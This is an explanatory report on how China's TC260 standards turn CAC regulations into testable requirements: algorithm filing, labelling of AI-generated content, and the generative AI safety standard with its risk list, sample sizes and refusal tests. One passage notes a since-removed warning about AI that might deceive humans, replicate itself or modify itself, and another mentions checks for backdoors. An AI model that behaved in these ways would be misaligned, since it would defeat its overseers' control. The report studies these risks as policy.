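# How TC260 standards put China's AI regulations into practice

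## The regulator, the standards committee and the documents they issue

China governs artificial intelligence through separate regulations and technical standards rather than a single law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, has done most of the drafting of the regulations, and National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) has written many of the standards. The regulations create legal duties, mostly in general terms. The standards contain much of the detail that a company's engineers need, such as thresholds and test sizes.

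Two texts on generative AI show the difference. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have governed public chatbots and image generators since August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to take "effective measures" to make generated content more accurate and reliable, in the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), part of an online archive of AI laws and policies. The article includes no test of effectiveness, but the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 (the 2025 standard) sets one by requiring at least 90 percent of sampled model output to be free of 31 listed risks. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, renders the standard's term for this share as the "qualified rate".

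The two clauses differ slightly in scope. Only two of the 31 risks concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers, while most of the others concern prohibited content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. But the standard's five groups of risks follow the five numbered items of Article 4 in order, so the full list is in effect a version of the article that an engineer can test a model against.

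The title of the standard contains the Chinese word *anquan*, which can mean "security" or "safety". The drafters' English title uses "security". CSET chose "safety" in most places because the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, and less with deliberate abuse or sabotage. In English, "basic safety requirements" and "basic security requirements" may well refer to the same document.

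### Three regulations

The CAC led the drafting of all three regulations. According to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, the CAC writes the draft, often with experts from institutes that belong to other ministries, and then brings those ministries in as co-signatories of the final text. This gives the ministries a stake in the regulation and adds to the means of enforcing it (Sheehan 2023, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*).

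The recommendation provisions came first. The CAC issued them on 31 December 2021 with three other bodies: the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the ministries for public security and for industry and information technology. The provisions took effect on 1 March 2022 and apply to online services in mainland China that use algorithms to personalise, rank, filter or generate information, or to dispatch work, as food-delivery platforms do. In the translation by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022), providers must "uphold mainstream value orientations", publish the basic principles of their algorithms and let users switch recommendations off. They may not use a customer's habits to charge unreasonably different prices. Sheehan traces the regulation to a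 Communist Party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance's news apps; the clauses on workers and prices were added later, as other complaints about algorithms grew. The provisions also set up the algorithm filing, a CAC registry that the two later regulations reuse.

The deep synthesis provisions cover AI-generated and AI-edited text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. The technology company Tencent promoted the term "deep synthesis" as a milder alternative to "deepfakes". The CAC issued the provisions with the industry and public security ministries on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. Providers must verify users' real identities, review users' inputs and the resulting outputs, and label content that could mislead the public, according to AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*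 (2022). Some duties also apply to companies that supply the technology to other providers, and app stores must check that the services they carry have completed their assessments and filings.

Seven bodies issued the Interim Measures on 10 July 2023: the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries of education, industry, public security, and science and technology. The measures took effect on 15 August. They cover generative AI services for the public in mainland China, including access through programming interfaces, and exempt companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Providers need lawful sources of training data, consent or another legal ground for using personal information, clear rules for the people who annotate data, and a working complaints channel.

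This regulation is vague partly because its requirements were loosened after the first draft. The draft of April 2023 required generated content to be "true and accurate", a standard that Sheehan thought chatbots might never meet. The final text only requires providers to take effective measures to increase accuracy. Article 16 tells the competent departments to write further "rules or guidelines" for different types and grades of service.

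### The "public opinion" test

All three regulations place extra duties on services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities". Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC.

The phrase predates all three and comes from CAC rules that took effect on 30 November 2018. DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018) translates the definition, which has two parts. The first lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short video, livestreaming, mini-apps and similar services. The second covers any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or could incite people "to engage in specific activities". The definition has no minimum number of users, and its second part is open-ended, so the authorities have wide discretion over who falls within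 it.

Under the 2018 rules, a provider may assess itself or hire an outside body. It must submit its report before it launches a service of this kind or adds new technology that greatly changes one. It must also report within 30 working days after a marked rise in users changes the service's influence on opinion, or after unlawful information spreads that existing safeguards struggle to contain. The report goes to the local internet regulator and the police, who review it on paper and can order a repeat assessment or inspect the company on site. According to DigiChina's commentary, the CAC benefited from looking at outcomes and leaving the methods to companies, because it could compare how different companies solved the same problem and adjust its own approach.

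### TC260 and its two lines of authority

TC260 is one of China's national technical committees. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) approves each committee to plan, draft and review standards in one field, and the committees have no legal personality, according to *如何申报国家级 TC 委员*, a guide for would-be members on the website of Shenzhen's market regulator. TC260 dates from 15 April 2002, and for years its name had "information security" where it now has "cybersecurity". *National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee*, a database entry from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, still uses the older name. By April 2026 TC260 had published over 400 national standards and had more than 80 in development, according to *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026), a report by SESEC, a European-funded project that follows Chinese standardisation. The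 China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a state institute, runs the committee's secretariat.

The committee formally answers to the SAC, which published the 2025 standard jointly with SAMR, but it also has close ties to the CAC. Its chairman, Wang Jingtao, is a deputy director of the CAC, and the agenda in SESEC (2026) lists him as speaking at the committee's plenary session on 31 March 2026, just before an official from SAMR. The connection goes back at least a decade. A CAC vice minister presided over the first meeting of TC260's second committee, and Lu Wei, then head of the CAC, gave a keynote speech there, according to USITO's *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation*. Outside descriptions often leave out the SAC. The law firm MoFo describes TC260 as "overseen by" the CAC, and the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics,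 places it under the CAC. These are fair descriptions of who steers the committee, though the SAC and SAMR still control the formal route to a national standard.

CSET's translation of the 2025 standard names 41 drafting organisations. CESI is listed first and the national computer emergency response centre second. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security also took part, as did eight universities, including Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan. More than half of the 41 are companies, among them Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Ant, iFlytek, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Several of these companies sell services the standard covers, so they helped set the tests for their own products. The list does not include the CAC, and it does not show who wrote which clause or how much the companies shaped the standard.

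No foreign company appears among the 41 either, though that may change. SESEC reports that TC260 set up a working group on AI security in spring 2026 under Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and that the group's 89 member organisations include the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens.

### Four kinds of document

The *Standardization Law*, as revised by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress in 2017, divides national standards into two classes. Under Article 2, mandatory standards "must" be implemented, while the state only "encourages" the use of recommended ones. TC260 also produces two lighter kinds of text, which Article 2 does not mention.

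| Document | Issuer | Procedure | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standard (GB) | The State Council, or a body that it authorises | A government department proposes the standard and organises drafting, consultation and technical review | Binding |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | SAMR and the SAC | A technical committee such as TC260 organises drafting; consultation, review and official approval follow | Voluntary, unless another rule makes it binding |
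| Technical document | TC260, in its own name | TC260 drafts and releases the text without the approval procedure for national standards | None of its own |
| Practice guide | TC260's secretariat | The secretariat drafts the guide, in some cases with public comment | None; guidance only |

Unlike other standards, mandatory standards must serve health, the safety of life and property, national or ecological security, or the basic needs of economic and social management. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Measures for the Administration of Mandatory National Standards* (2020) also require that a department be able to punish violations of a mandatory standard under an existing law, administrative regulation or departmental rule. A mandatory standard therefore depends on another legal text for its penalties.

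One such standard, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect on 1 September 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. The CAC has since proposed another, on AI agents, with China Mobile leading the drafting. SESEC reports a dispute over whether this second standard should be mandatory, because the definition of an agent is still unclear and some of those involved fear that binding rules at this stage would hold the technology back.

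A technical document is quicker to produce than a national standard. In *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*, the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024) describes such documents as preparation for a national standard or as "quasi-standards" that fill the gap until one exists. TC260 issued *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024) in its own name on 29 February 2024, and SAMR and the SAC published the 2025 national standard that developed from it about fourteen months later.

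Practice guides have the lowest status of these documents. MoFo says they are meant to publicise laws and standards and give practical advice. They can still be a first step towards a national standard. In March 2026 the secretariat released a draft guide on internet-connected cameras as the testing basis for a planned CAC labelling scheme, and within weeks a TC260 working group was discussing a national standard that would build on the guide.

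### How a voluntary standard comes to matter in law

Legal scholars Chen and Liu (2024) argue in *Restore the True Face of Mandatory Standard* that even a mandatory standard is not law. They write that it contains technical requirements rather than rights and duties, and that its force is an "external constraint" that comes from legislation. If they are right, the gap between mandatory (GB) and recommended (GB/T) standards is narrower than it appears, because a recommended standard can also get force from outside.

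One way a rule can bring in standards is by citing them, either by naming a particular standard or by referring to "standards" in general. For statutes and State Council regulations, *Research on the Relationship and Model of Referencing Standards in Laws* (Li, Che and Chen, 2023) recommends a general reference with a separate list of the standards it covers. For departmental rules, which include the CAC's regulations, it would allow either that method or direct citation.

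The 2018 assessment rules require providers to assess whether they have put into effect the security measures found in laws, regulations, departmental rules "and standards", but do not list the standards. The Interim Measures name no standard, but Article 17 requires public-opinion services to undergo a security assessment under "relevant state provisions", which MoFo takes to mean the 2018 rules. This gives the Interim Measures a legal link to TC260's work, but a weak one, because the 2018 rules do not make clear whether "standards" includes recommended standards.

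A standard can also gain force without being cited, because an official who has to judge whether a company's measures are "effective" needs criteria. TC260 wrote the 2025 standard partly to supply them. The scope clause offers it as a reference for oversight departments and outside evaluators, and the introduction ties it to filing, testing and evaluation. A company that needs the CAC to accept its filing therefore has good reason to reach 90 percent, even though the "T" in GB/T marks the standard as voluntary. Jia Kai, a governance scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, made the same point about the 2024 technical document in a policy brief on algorithm assessment, *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑*. Jia wrote that the document is not mandatory and that its effect depends on how regulators, developers and evaluators understand and use it.

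Accounts of how the regulations and standards fit together usually put the regulation first. Geopolitechs describes the Interim Measures as broad, says that industry needed more detailed guidance, and presents the national standard as the government's response. The China Media Project describes TC260's job as fleshing out policies "from the top" so that industry professionals can follow them. This account combines two claims, that the CAC regulates before TC260 acts and that the CAC writes general duties while TC260 writes the detail. One can be true without the other, because a committee can start drafting before a regulation is final and a regulator can write precise requirements of its own.

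## Recommendation algorithms and synthetic media: from filing duties to a mandatory labelling standard

The CAC itself supplied much of the detail of the recommendation provisions through the forms in an online registry, and TC260's most closely related standard took effect two years after the regulation. TC260 had a larger part in the rules on synthetic media. It published labelling guidance in 2023, and a mandatory standard came out in 2025 alongside a new CAC-led labelling regulation.

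### The algorithm registry

Article 24 of the recommendation provisions requires providers of public-opinion services to file within ten working days of starting a service. According to DigiChina's translation, they must submit their name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text they intend to publish. They must also report changes within ten working days. If the papers are complete, the national or provincial internet regulator has 30 working days to accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry. The provider must then display the number on its website or app.

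The first deadline is counted from launch, so Article 24 does not require advance approval, although the procedure later moved closer to licensing for generative AI. A provider that fails to file risks a warning and an order to correct the failure. If it refuses, or the case is serious, the authorities can fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. Article 27 separately requires a security assessment "according to relevant State regulations" but does not describe the method.

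The registry went online on 1 March 2022, the day the provisions took effect, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022). A guide for local companies by Guangzhou's industry and information technology bureau, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists the four documents that the system requires:

- a letter of commitment
- a statement of how the company carries out its responsibility for algorithm security
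- the self-assessment report
- the text for publication

The statement on responsibility corresponds to Article 7 and does not appear in Article 24. Article 7 requires companies to have management systems for ethics review, data protection, incident response and other matters, and the registry turned this general duty into a document that an official can check. Before a company can file an algorithm, it has to register itself and the authorities have to approve its details.

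The published part of a filing briefly covers the algorithm's basic principle, operating mechanism, use and purpose. On the disclosure page of Youku, a large video platform (*优酷算法推荐服务公示*), the entry for personalised recommendations lists the data the algorithm uses, including gender, age, region, and viewing and search records. The entry for the search algorithm mentions keyword matching, a neural network that finds related videos, and a step that adds variety to the results. A user learns roughly how the search works, but the entry contains no weights or test results.

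In *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, Liu Tianlong (2025) criticises the lack of a proper disclosure mechanism. Liu also argues that the limits of what companies must submit are unclear, and that the legal nature of a filing is disputed.

### The machine-learning security standard

The closest TC260 text is GB/T 42888-2023, a recommended standard published as SAMR's *Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms* (2023). It covers both the technology and the services built on it, from design to retirement. Each set of requirements has a matching set of assessment methods, and a separate chapter covers preparation, planning, the assessment itself, conclusions and reporting. Under the scope clause, regulators can also use the standard as a reference for their own assessments.

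Annex A sets out the requirements for recommendation services, and Annex B sets out the methods for assessing them. Both are "normative", meaning they form part of the standard's requirements. They take up about half of the document, according to the page numbers in SAMR's table of contents. A company writing the self-assessment report for its filing could therefore find a procedure in the standard that the provisions lack.

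But it could not have used the final text when the registry opened. The dates of the two documents overlap in an unexpected way:

| Date | Standard | Recommendation provisions |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2021 | TC260 completes the draft | |
| 4 August 2021 | Public consultation opens, until 2 October | |
| 27 August 2021 | | The CAC publishes its draft, for comment until 26 September |
| 31 December 2021 | | The CAC and three other bodies issue the final text |
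| 1 March 2022 | | In force |
| 6 August 2023 | SAMR and the SAC publish the standard | |
| 1 March 2024 | In force | |

TC260 was consulting on its draft standard more than three weeks before the CAC published a draft of the regulation. CSET's *Security specification and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms* (2021) gives the date of the draft standard, Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Security specifications and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms* gives the consultation dates, and DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) gives the dates for the CAC's draft.

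TC260 did not necessarily write the standard with that regulation in mind. CSET describes the 2021 draft as guidance for developers, with procedures for assessing how susceptible algorithms are to cyberattacks. The final version defines an "algorithmic recommendation service" by the same five types of algorithm as Article 2 of the provisions. TC260 probably adapted a more technical project to the regulation as the two developed, though the standard's drafters may already have known what the CAC was planning.

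By May 2023 the committee was presenting its work as support for the regulations. TC260's *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）* (2023), a white paper by one of its working groups, called the algorithm standard China's first national standard on AI security. It also proposed speeding up work on standards that would "refine and support" the recommendation provisions, the deep synthesis provisions and the planned rules on generative AI. Its proposals included a security standard for deep synthesis services and a standard on automated decisions about people.

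### Workers, prices and the off switch

The recommendation provisions also protect people from uses of algorithms that have little to do with cybersecurity. In addition to the rule on prices and the option to turn off recommendations, Article 20 requires work-dispatch platforms to protect workers' pay and rest.

TC260 eventually produced a standard that touches on these duties. SAMR's *Security requirements for automated decision making based on personal information* (2025), numbered GB/T 45392-2025, took effect on 1 October 2025, more than three and a half years after the provisions. It has special clauses on labour relations, information push and commercial marketing, and commercial transactions. MLex's *China sets security standards for automated decision-making using personal data* (2025) also mentions loan approvals and situations involving children and the elderly.

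The standard at best partly matches the provisions. It is voluntary, and it applies to decisions based on personal information, which is a different scope from that of the provisions. The clauses on labour relations, special groups and information push all begin on the same page, so the first two must be brief. No heading mentions an option to turn recommendations off. The drafting organisations include Douyin, Kuaishou, Ctrip, Alibaba and Ant, whose own recommendations or prices could come under the standard.

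Article 5 of the provisions encourages industry associations to write standards, and at least one has done so. The Internet Society of China's *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范* (2025) covers how platforms should manage recommendation algorithms, including how they should protect users' rights. A state research institute proposed it, and Kuaishou, Alibaba and others helped to draft it. It builds on TC260's security standard, GB/T 42888-2023, which it lists among its references, but it covers wider duties.

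### From a duty to label to a practice guide

Article 9 of the recommendation provisions already requires a platform that finds algorithmically generated content without a label to add one before letting the content spread further. It does not specify how the platform should recognise such content or what the label should look like.

The deep synthesis provisions place duties on the services that create the content. Article 16 requires them to add a technical mark that does not interfere with use, and to keep logs. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label in a reasonable position on content that might confuse or mislead the public. It lists chatbots and writing tools that imitate people, synthetic voices, face swaps and other manipulated images of people, realistic virtual scenes, and a general category of other services that generate or significantly alter content.

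These articles established the two layers that later rules kept, a label that people can see and a mark that software can read. But an engineer would still have to decide the label's wording, text size and time on screen. The provisions also did not define a common format for the technical mark. If every company designed its own, a platform might be unable to read the marks in files from other services.

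TC260 first addressed this in August 2023, the month the Interim Measures took effect, in a practice guide (TC260-PG-20233A) on methods for labelling the output of generative AI services. The guide, which followed the deep synthesis provisions, was not binding. A later regulation made detailed labelling compulsory, and *China released new measures for labelling AI generated and synthetic content* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the visible and hidden labels in that regulation resemble those in the guide.

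### The regulation and the mandatory standard of 2025

The CAC released a draft of that regulation, the labelling measures, in September 2024. It published the final text with the industry and public security ministries and the broadcasting regulator on 14 March 2025, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). Article 2 ties the measures to all three earlier regulations, according to Sidley's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The measures therefore elaborate existing duties rather than create a separate regime.

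The cover of SAMR's mandatory standard GB 45438-2025, *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), gives 28 February 2025 as its date of issue, two weeks before the CAC published the measures. Both took effect on 1 September 2025. The standard's introduction names the measures as its basis, so the drafters must have worked on the two together.

The CAC was behind both the legal duty and the technical standard, so the division of labour was also less clear than the usual account suggests. Loeb & Loeb credit TC260 and SAMR with finalising the standard, but its foreword, in the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, says the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission proposed and manages it. That office is the same institution as the CAC, under its Communist Party name.

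The newsletter Geopolitechs presents the joint release as a response to companies' frustration with vague rules. It describes mandatory standards as having almost the authority of law, and suggests that compliance staff may find them more useful than the legal provisions. At the same time, the regulators released a practice guide with rules for the codes that identify service providers in hidden labels.

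### Visible labels

The standard contains a formula for the wording. A written label must include "artificial intelligence" or "AI", together with "generated", "synthesised" or both. The only shorter form is a superscript "AI" in text. The other requirements depend on the medium:

| Content | Form | Position | Minimum size or duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Written label or superscript "AI" | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | None, but font and colour must be clear |
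| Image | Written label | Edge or corner | Letters at least 5% of the shortest side in height |
| Audio | Spoken label or a rhythm of short, long, short, short | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | None; speech at a normal pace |
| Video | Written label | Edge or corner of the opening frame; optional later in the video | Letters at least 5% of the shortest side; at least 2 seconds at normal speed |
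| Virtual scene | Written label | Edge or corner of the opening frame; optional later | Letters at least 5% of the shortest side |

The audio rhythm is Morse code for "AI". For voice assistants and similar services, "beginning" and "end" refer to the beginning and end of each round of conversation. For text and audio, a chatbot or other interactive service can instead keep a written notice on the screen, near the content or elsewhere in the interface, such as at the bottom or in the background.

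The label inside a video needs to appear for only two seconds at the start, even in a ten-minute film. The labelling measures also require a notice near the video player, which someone who joins the film late can still see. But that notice is not part of the file, so a person who receives an extract by another route may see neither the label nor the notice. The hidden label is more useful in such cases, if it stays with the file.

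An annex on typical uses lists the services in Article 17 of the deep synthesis provisions and adds text-to-image, music and text-to-video generators. The annex is only informative, but it makes clear in practice that Article 17's general category covers ordinary image generators.

### An AI-generated image from creation to posting

Suppose a user asks Company A's image generator for a picture of a flooded street, then posts the result on Platform B. Company A must put a label such as "AI generated" at an edge or in a corner of the picture. The letters must be at least 5 percent as high as the picture's shorter side is long, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,536 pixels needs letters at least 52 pixels high. The downloaded file must contain this label too.

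Company A also writes a hidden label into the file's metadata, the descriptive data that a file carries alongside the picture. The standard prescribes an entry called "AIGC" with seven fields. Platform B updates some of them when the user posts the picture:

| Field | When Company A creates the image | When Platform B publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 1, for AI-generated | 1 |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of Company A | Unchanged |
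| ProduceID | Company A's number for the image | Unchanged |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional security data from Company A | Unchanged |
| ContentPropagator | Same as ContentProducer | Name or code of Platform B |
| PropagateID | Same as ProduceID | Platform B's number for the image |
| ReservedCode2 | Available for the distributor | Optional security data from Platform B |

A file may record only one distributor alongside the original producer, so it does not keep a full history of reposts. The values should consist mainly of basic Latin letters, digits and symbols. Chinese company names do not fit this character set, which helps explain why the regulators published rules for provider codes at the same time.

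The labelling measures also require users who post generated content to declare it and use the platform's labelling function. Platform B must check the metadata. If it finds Company A's hidden label, it adds a clear notice around the post that the picture is AI-generated.

The user may have posted a screenshot instead, which is a new file without Company A's entry. If the user declares that AI made the picture, Platform B treats it as possibly generated and writes the value 2. If the user makes no declaration but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it treats the picture as suspected AI content and writes the value 3. Platforms can therefore warn viewers even when they aren't certain that AI made a picture.

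A user can also lawfully obtain a picture without the visible label by asking Company A for one, though the hidden label remains compulsory. The company may agree once its user agreement has made the user's labelling duties clear, and it must then keep records of the recipient for at least six months.

### Removing labels, and the penalties

The example also shows how easily labels can disappear. A user can crop out a label at the edge of a picture, and a screenshot discards the metadata. A digital watermark, which slightly changes the picture's data, would be harder to lose, but the standard permits watermarks without requiring them. A signature in the reserved field can expose changes to the metadata, but it doesn't help if someone removes the whole entry.

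The measures prohibit anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or concealing the labels, or supplying tools for doing so, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* (2025). The word "maliciously" narrows the ban, so someone who takes a screenshot for convenience might not violate it, although that person still has to declare the content when posting it.

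When a user deliberately hides that a picture is AI-generated, the system depends on the platform's ability to detect it. The standard gives honest companies and users precise instructions and prescribes the label to apply after detection. But it sets no minimum detection rate or other numerical test for detection, which is the hardest technical task.

The labelling measures set no fines themselves and refer the authorities to other laws and regulations. Under one of these, the recommendation provisions, a platform that fails to label generated content as Article 9 requires faces the same warnings and fines as one that fails to file its algorithm. The maximum fine of 100,000 yuan is small for a large platform, but the authorities can also order the platform to suspend updates.

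App stores may exert stronger pressure because they can cut off a service's access to users. Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan of the law firm Han Kun (2023) describe an early case in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. On 31 July 2023 a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. Its notice to developers cited the deep synthesis provisions and missing licences but did not mention labels. The labelling measures now require stores to ask whether an app generates content with AI and, if it does, to examine the developer's labelling materials before listing it.

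## Generative AI services: how general duties became numerical tests

The labelling rules concern where content comes from, while the rules for generative AI services also cover the content itself, which is harder to measure. The Interim Measures contain no method for the security assessment that Article 17 requires. TC260 published a draft method, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), on 11 October 2023, eight weeks after the regulation took effect. The draft already had the 31 risks, the main sample sizes and all the pass marks of the current standard. Over the next eighteen months, the drafters rewrote many of the clauses around these numbers but hardly changed the numbers.

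### Four versions of one text

TC260 chose a technical document because companies urgently needed guidance and this format requires no open call for drafters, according to SESEC's *China Issued the Technical Document on Basic Security Requirements*. Chinese and foreign companies could question the drafters at closed-door briefings, but the committee took comments only by email. It released the final version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in February 2024.

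A draft national standard, SAMR's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), followed in May. According to SESEC, the plan at that stage was for companies to assess themselves in pilot trials, with help from a technical support group. The final text, SAMR's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), is dated 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November.

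The clause on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies adapt, changed most visibly. The October 2023 draft barred providers from building on a foundation model unless its maker had filed it with the authorities. The 2024 technical document narrowed this to public services built on a third party's model. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* warned that the rule, if enforced, would hurt Chinese start-ups that used Meta's Llama 2. According to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, some Chinese lawyers thought a company could still get approval if it fine-tuned a foreign model enough. The May 2024 draft dropped the clause, and it did not return. Article 7 of the Interim Measures still requires foundation models to have "lawful sources", a much vaguer test.

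Only the 2024 technical document included a note on long-term risks. The note told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. The document included no test for any of these risks. The drafters removed the note in May 2024, which did not reduce what companies had to measure but did remove the text's only passage on dangerous capabilities of this kind.

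The rules on user data became looser. Under the first draft, a provider had to agree with each user whether it could train on that person's input, and offer an off switch within four clicks of the main screen. From 2024 the off switch and a clear notice were enough. All four versions require "user authorization records" for such data but don't explain what counts as authorisation, so accepting the terms of service may be enough.

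TC260's first draft was stricter in one respect than the regulation it supported. It stated that answers "shall not contain erroneous content", although the CAC had already dropped its own demand for accurate content. The 2024 technical document instead called for technical measures to reduce errors, in line with the regulation.

Two other clauses from 2024 were later dropped. One required providers to suspend users after three prohibited inputs in a row or five in a day; since May 2024 providers have set and published their own limits. The other required an assessment of whether chip and software supplies were secure, and was removed only in the final version. The 2025 standard added checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and rules for models that run on a user's device.

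The May 2024 draft also moved the sampling tests from the main text to an appendix "for reference". The final version kept the 90 percent pass mark for answers in the appendix but also put it back in the main text, in clause 5.2, with the word "shall". The limit on bad data sources stayed in the main text throughout.

### From articles to clauses

SESEC's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024) matches whole standards to articles of the Interim Measures. It pairs a standard on training data with Article 7, one on annotation with Article 8, and the future 2025 standard with the filing duty in Article 17. At the level of clauses, the 2025 standard alone covers far more of the regulation:

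| Interim Measures | Duty | 2025 standard | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art. 4 (content) | Avoid prohibited, discriminatory and rights-violating content; improve accuracy | 5.2, Appendix A | List of 31 risks; 90 percent pass mark |
| Art. 7 (training data) | Use lawful sources; respect intellectual property and personal data; improve quality and diversity | 4.1, 4.2 | 5 percent limit per source; several sources for each language and data type; licences, contracts and collection records |
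| Art. 8 (annotation) | Write clear rules, check samples, train annotators | 4.3 | Different people for annotation and review; human approval of every safety annotation |
| Art. 10 (minors) | Disclose intended users and uses; prevent overreliance by minors | 6.1, 6.2 | Controls for guardians; restrictions on paid services |
| Art. 11 (user input) | Keep input confidential; do not collect or keep personal data unnecessarily or unlawfully | 4.1.3(d), 6.3 | Authorisation records and an off switch for training on input |
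| Art. 14 (illegal content and use) | Stop illegal content, correct the model, act against offending users, report to the authorities | 5.3, 6.5 | Monitoring of inputs; published rules on suspension |
| Art. 15 (complaints) | Provide a channel and time limits | 6.4 | Examples of channels, such as telephone and email |
| Art. 17 (assessment) | Carry out a security assessment | 5.4, Appendix B | Question banks, samples and pass marks; a new assessment after important updates |

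The standard does not always match the articles it implements. Article 11, in AGORA's text, does not mention training, so TC260 added the off switch. Clause 6.3 does not address how long a company may keep a conversation. Article 14 requires providers to report illegal content to the authorities, but no clause of the standard covers that reporting.

### The 31 risks

The same list of risks serves for training data and for answers. The amount of preparation differs by group:

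| Group | Risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk | "Should refuse" questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.1 Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| A.2 Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, region, gender, health | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| A.3 Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | None | 20 | None |
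| A.4 Violations of others' rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, use of a person's likeness | None | 20 | None |
| A.5 Unsuitability for sensitive services | 2 | Gross inaccuracy, unhelpful answers | None | 20 | None |

All the figures are minimums. The keyword library must also have at least 10,000 entries in total, four times the sum of the per-risk figures, and the company should update it weekly.

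Bit Wise concludes from this weighting that political censorship is the "bottom line" of the standard. The keyword figures support that reading, since the standard requires twice as many keywords per risk for A.1 as for A.2. But A.1 also covers terrorism and pornography, and the standard requires as many test questions per risk for discrimination as for subversion. The difference in keywords may also have a practical reason, since a keyword list can pick out a slogan or a slur but can't establish that a paragraph infringes copyright.

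### The tests for one chatbot

Suppose a company plans to launch a text-only chatbot in Chinese. It first chooses data sources, which may be websites, commercial suppliers or open datasets. It samples 2,000 pages from one web forum and finds that 130 contain illegal or unhealthy information, meaning any of the 29 risks in groups A.1 to A.4. That is 6.5 percent, above the 5 percent limit, so the company may not collect the forum's data. A news site with 3 percent passes, but the company must sample its data again after collecting it. The standard sets no sample size for either check.

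The company then filters everything it has collected, leaving 50 million documents. People read a random 4,000 of them, and at least 96 percent must be free of the listed risks. Software checks another sample of at least 10 percent of the total, here 5 million documents, and 98 percent must pass. The pass mark may be higher for software because keyword lists and classifiers miss problems that a reader would notice.

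Even if every source were exactly at the 5 percent limit, the filter would have to remove only about a fifth of the bad documents to reach the 96 percent required by the manual test. Documenting the sources may be the heavier burden. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data and protecting intellectual property are difficult to enforce. Alibaba argued in April 2024 that regulators should control training data less and outputs more.

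To test the chatbot's answers, the company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14, which adds up to 1,130. The company can distribute the remaining 870 among the risks as it likes. It draws 1,000 questions for people to mark and 1,000 for software to mark, and the chatbot has to score at least 90 percent in both tests.

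These marks apply to the model's output before any filtering, so the company can't pass by putting a strict filter in front of a weak model. If the filters work, users should see fewer bad answers than testers do.

Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One contains questions that the chatbot should refuse, on the 17 risks in A.1 and A.2. The other contains questions that it should answer, many of them close to the same subjects. These cover China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health, so a chatbot that avoided politics altogether would pass the first test but fail the second.

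| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, manual | 4,000 items | 96% free of listed risks | 160 |
| Training data, software | 10% of all items | 98% free of listed risks | 100,000 in a sample of 5 million |
| Answers, manual | 1,000 questions | 90% free of listed risks | 100 |
| Answers, software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of listed risks | 100 |
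| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

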